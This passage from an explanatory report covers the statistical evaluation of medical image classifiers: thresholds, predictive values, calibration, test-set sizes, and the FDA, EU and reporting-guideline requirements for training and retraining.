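Saliency maps did not help to identify the errors. Roberts and colleagues had recommended these maps to make models interpretable, and DeGrave and colleagues used them to find shortcuts across many images. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a doctor could use a map to spot a likely error in a single patient. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this to an error detector based on the network's own confidence. This raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011 at any hospital. When the convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest,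 it made slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a warning rule fitted at the NIH made error detection worse in Hanoi.

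## What a clinic, a regulator and a reporting guideline need to know

A clinic uses its network at one threshold, and the network can perform badly there despite a good AUC, as the missed oedema cases at Stanford showed. The AUC doesn't show how many patients the network will miss at that threshold, how many false alarms it will raise or whether its scores can be read as probabilities. Regulators and reporting guidelines cover most of these points, but none of the main documents sets a minimum number of training images or requires developers to repeat the training.

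### A threshold set on twenty diseased patients

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of diseased patients flagged, and reduces specificity, the share of healthy patients cleared. Because AUC summarises all possible thresholds, two classifiers with the same AUC can perform differently at the threshold a clinic uses. Suppose the scores of diseased and healthy patients each follow a bell curve, the AUC is 0.90 and the specificity is 90%. The sensitivity is 79% if the standard deviation of the scores is twice as large for diseased patients as for healthy ones, but 62% if it is twice as large for healthy patients.

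A developer with few labelled images also has few cases for setting the threshold. If a validation set has 20 diseased patients and the threshold catches 18 of them, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but true sensitivities from about 68% to 99% are reasonably compatible with that result (the exact 95% interval). At a true sensitivity of 68.3%, the classifier would catch 18 or more of 20 patients only 2.5% of the time, and at 98.8% it would catch 18 or fewer just as rarely. The simple formula for a proportion gives 77% to 103%, which is too high at the lower end and impossible at the upper end.

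Even the exact interval is valid only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at these 20 patients, and developers often use the same patients to choose it. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold to the 18th-highest score among the diseased patients. A new diseased patient's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 gaps around the existing 20 scores, and 18 of those gaps are above the threshold. The expected sensitivity is therefore 18/21, or 86%, and there is about a one in five chance that it is below 80%. Retraining changes the scores, so the developer has to set the threshold again, which introduces a new error of this kind.

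### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

A doctor with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the patient has the disease. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), which depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and 2% of 10,000 patients have the disease. The classifier flags 180 of the 200 diseased patients and 980 of the 9,800 healthy ones. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged patients, or about 15%, have the disease. The next table shows the same classifier at three prevalences. The highest prevalence is that of pneumonia in the official test set of the Kermany radiographs.

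| Prevalence | Positive results that are true | Negative results that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 62.5% | 94% | 84% |

A predictive value from a test set with 62.5% pneumonia would therefore be very misleading for screening. A PPV of 15% may be acceptable if a positive result only leads a radiologist to look at the image sooner, but not if it leads directly to treatment.

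When a disease is rare, positive predictive value (PPV) depends mostly on specificity, because nearly everyone tested is healthy. If the developer measured a specificity of 90% on only 20 healthy patients, its 95% confidence interval is 68% to 99%. With 2% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, the PPV could be anywhere from about 5% to 60%.

Reaching 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity together is also harder than it may seem. It requires an AUC of about 0.965 if the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a classifier with an AUC of 0.90 can reach only about 82% on both measures at once, and at 2% prevalence only 8% of its positive results would be correct.

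### Calibration and the seed

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it turns out to be right. Among patients given an 80% chance of disease, about 80% should have it. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by the network's confidence in its chosen class, compare the average confidence with the accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

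ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If a network is 90% confident about each of the 100 images in a bin and classifies 75 of them correctly, the bin has a gap of 15 percentage points.

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration error for models pre-trained on images and text, mostly with 16 labelled images per class. On photographs of the retina, BiomedCLIP's error averaged 3.88 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points over three seeds. MedCLIP's error averaged 6.69 points, with a standard deviation of 2.49 points, more than a third of the average.

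With only three seeds, the true standard deviation could be from 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured one if the results are normally distributed. The tenfold difference between BiomedCLIP and MedCLIP is probably real, although they are the two extremes among the models tested. The difference between BiomedCLIP and a general CLIP model, at 0.49 points, could easily be due to chance. The researchers kept the data splits fixed, so drawing new training images would probably add variation.

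Calibration can also get worse while accuracy improves. When Sharifdeen and colleagues moved MedCLIP from one chest radiograph collection to another, its accuracy rose from 65.8% to 79.2% and its calibration error from 24.0 to 29.0 points. BiomedCLIP's calibration error rose less, from 7.8 to 9.0 points.

Developers can correct calibration after training, for example with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on labelled images. In a two-class task, this doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same. But the calibration method that works best on the original data may not work best elsewhere. In 30 comparisons between original and new collections, the methods' rankings on the two had an average correlation of −0.06, which is practically zero. A clinic that wants to use scores as probabilities therefore needs to check them on labelled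 images from its own patients.

### Calculating the size of a test set

The number of test patients depends on how precisely the developer wants to know the result. For an expected sensitivity p and a 95% margin of error d, the number of diseased patients needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 diseased patients. If the developer tests patients as they arrive at the clinic, the total number needed depends on the prevalence of the disease.

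| Margin for a sensitivity of 90% | Diseased patients | All patients at 20% prevalence | All patients at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 175 | 1,750 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 695 | 6,950 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 1,925 | 19,250 |

The formula is only a rough guide in the first row, where exact intervals are safer. Researchers can save effort by including a higher proportion of diseased patients, but they must then calculate predictive values using the clinic's real prevalence.

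A developer may instead want to show that sensitivity exceeds some minimum, such as 80%. In a test with 70 diseased patients, the classifier must catch at least 63 for the lower end of the exact 95% interval to be above 80%. But a classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% will catch fewer than 63 in a little under half of such tests, so a careful developer would plan for more patients.

The same formula works for calibration. It takes 385 patients with scores near 10% to check, to within 3 percentage points, whether their risk is 10%. Each subgroup also needs enough patients of its own. If a tenth of 385 diseased patients belong to a minority group, the margin of error for that group is nearly 10 percentage points.

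Authorised devices have often had smaller tests. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 devices authorised in the United States. Public documents gave the size of the evaluation for only 71 of them, and the median was 300. If 20% of 300 patients had the disease, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% would be almost 8 percentage points. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined summaries of 691 devices, most of them for radiology, and found that more than half didn't give the size of the training set.

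### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic image classifiers as medical devices. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published as a draft in January 2025, recommends what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell such software. Its recommendations are not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finalising the guidance a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so it was still a draft at that point.

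*AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises the main expectations. Manufacturers should explain the model's architecture, validate its performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the device for drift (changes in performance over time). The draft covers training and test data separately, and manufacturers should describe where each came from and how they kept the two independent. It also recommends confidence intervals and results for important subgroups. These recommendations concern the finished device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to show what would have happened with another seed or another draw of training images.

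A separate document covers retraining. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the first version to December 2024 and the current one to August 18, 2025. Under such a plan, the manufacturer describes in advance:

- which changes it intends to make
- how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version
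- what benefits and risks the changes could bring

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing submission (Fox, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*). Variation between runs matters most to the FDA in this plan, because the agency approves a training procedure as well as one set of weights. The guidance requires no minimum training set size or number of repeated runs, and relies instead on a test that every new version must pass before release.

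### European rules in late 2026

The European Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended. It also requires software to be repeatable and reliable, but this applies to the finished device, so a fixed network that always gives the same image the same score can meet the requirement even if retraining would change that score considerably.

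The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must assess whether they have enough suitable data and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify a number of images or require repeated training. Most image classifiers would count as high-risk, because software that helps doctors make a diagnosis usually needs an outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a narrow category of devices, such as some that manufacturers can certify themselves, may not count as high-risk.

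These requirements don't apply to medical devices yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit duties that duplicate those in product law. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where this applies.

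The arrangement could still change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act as part of a reform of the device rules, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to products in Section B. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

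Parliament had tried to make the same move in the July amendment, but the final compromise left it out. The campaign group Health Action International opposed the move in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. The industry association MedTech Europe supported it in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, arguing that safeguards such as data governance and robustness would remain, and that the bodies that already assess medical devices would check them. The outcome affects how closely someone examines a manufacturer's data, but neither arrangement would require evidence about variation between runs.

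### What authors have to report

Reporting guidelines list the information a paper should include so that readers can judge whether a model is good enough. They don't set a standard for the model's performance.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. Authors should explain how they determined the study size for development and for evaluation, and why each was sufficient. They should specify their performance measures, such as calibration, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They should describe how they validated the model internally. If they validate it by bootstrapping and repeat the entire training on every resampled set, they measure some of the variation that comes from which images were drawn for training.

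The items in the 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, come closest to covering the sources of variation between runs. Under the checklist, authors should report how they determined the sample size and whether they separated the data sets by image, by patient or at some other level. They should also describe the starting weights, the training procedure, how they selected the final model and how they measured uncertainty. The update discourages the word "validation", which some authors use for tuning a model and others for its final test. A paper that fully describes a single training run can satisfy all these items.

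STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Authors should explain the intended sample size, state the threshold and whether they chose it in advance, and report the precision of their accuracy estimates. Readers could then see whether the threshold was set on the same 20 patients used to measure sensitivity. The guideline concerns the accuracy of a particular test, so it barely addresses other networks that the same training might have produced.

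None of the three sets a minimum training size or requires repeated runs. A minimum would be hard to justify because the number of images needed depends so much on the task and the pre-trained model. Requiring repeated runs would be easier to defend for papers that recommend a training method, since readers will train new networks with it.

### Can a large test make up for a small training set?

A supporter of small training sets can argue that only the finished network affects patients. If it detects disease in 90% of 385 diseased patients in an independent test, its sensitivity is known to within 3 percentage points, whether it was trained on 40 images or 40,000. On this argument, a lucky training run is no objection, because the clinic will use the network which that run produced.

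This argument holds only if the test patients resemble those at the clinic, the images are free of the shortcuts that made many COVID-19 classifiers look accurate, and the developer fixes both the weights and the threshold before the test. The developer also must not try many networks on the test set and submit the best one, because with 139 diseased patients, the highest sensitivity measured among ten equally good networks could be up to about 4 percentage points too high on average.

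A clinic with 40 labelled images doesn't have 385 diseased patients for testing, and if it did, it would probably want to train on some of them. The argument is strongest when someone else holds the test set, such as a group of hospitals that tests classifiers from many developers. Several projects can then use the same labels, and developers never see the test images. Even such a group may have too few patients with a rare disease, and an ensemble that defers uncertain cases to a doctor would still need testing.

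### When hospitals retrain

A test of one fixed network doesn't cover the next version, because that version comes from a new training run. The problem grows when each hospital adapts a classifier to its own scanners with a few dozen local images. Each hospital then has a different network, but the product has only one test result.

Suppose 50 hospitals each fine-tune the same classifier, and the sensitivities of the 50 versions follow a bell curve with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 points. About eight hospitals would have a sensitivity below 85%, and about one of those would be below 80%. The manufacturer could truthfully report an average sensitivity of 90%, but at those eight or so hospitals the classifier would miss more than 15% of patients with the disease.

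Local testing would find such versions only if the hospitals had enough patients. Suppose a new version may be released if its measured sensitivity is at least 85%.

| True sensitivity of the new version | Passes with 20 diseased test patients | Passes with 139 diseased test patients |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | about 6% |
| 90% | 87% | about 97% |

With 20 patients, the test would approve a version with a true sensitivity of 80% four times in ten and reject a good version about one time in eight. Wrong approvals would be more common if a hospital kept retraining until a version passed. They would also be more common if a manufacturer reused the same test patients for every update, because it would gradually select versions that happen to perform well on those patients.

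The AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's change plans. A system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned in advance and the original assessment covered. Under either set of rules, a manufacturer could test the retraining procedure before asking for approval. It could run the procedure 30 times with different draws of local images and test every resulting network on the same large set of patients. Even if all 30 passed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, but 30 passes would be much better evidence than a single successful update.

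RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb argues that these models should be neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated. Separate rules could make it easier for hospitals to adapt models locally, which may help when their scanners or patients differ from those in the original data. But a single hospital usually has fewer test patients than a manufacturer, so lighter rules would make it more important for hospitals to share test sets.
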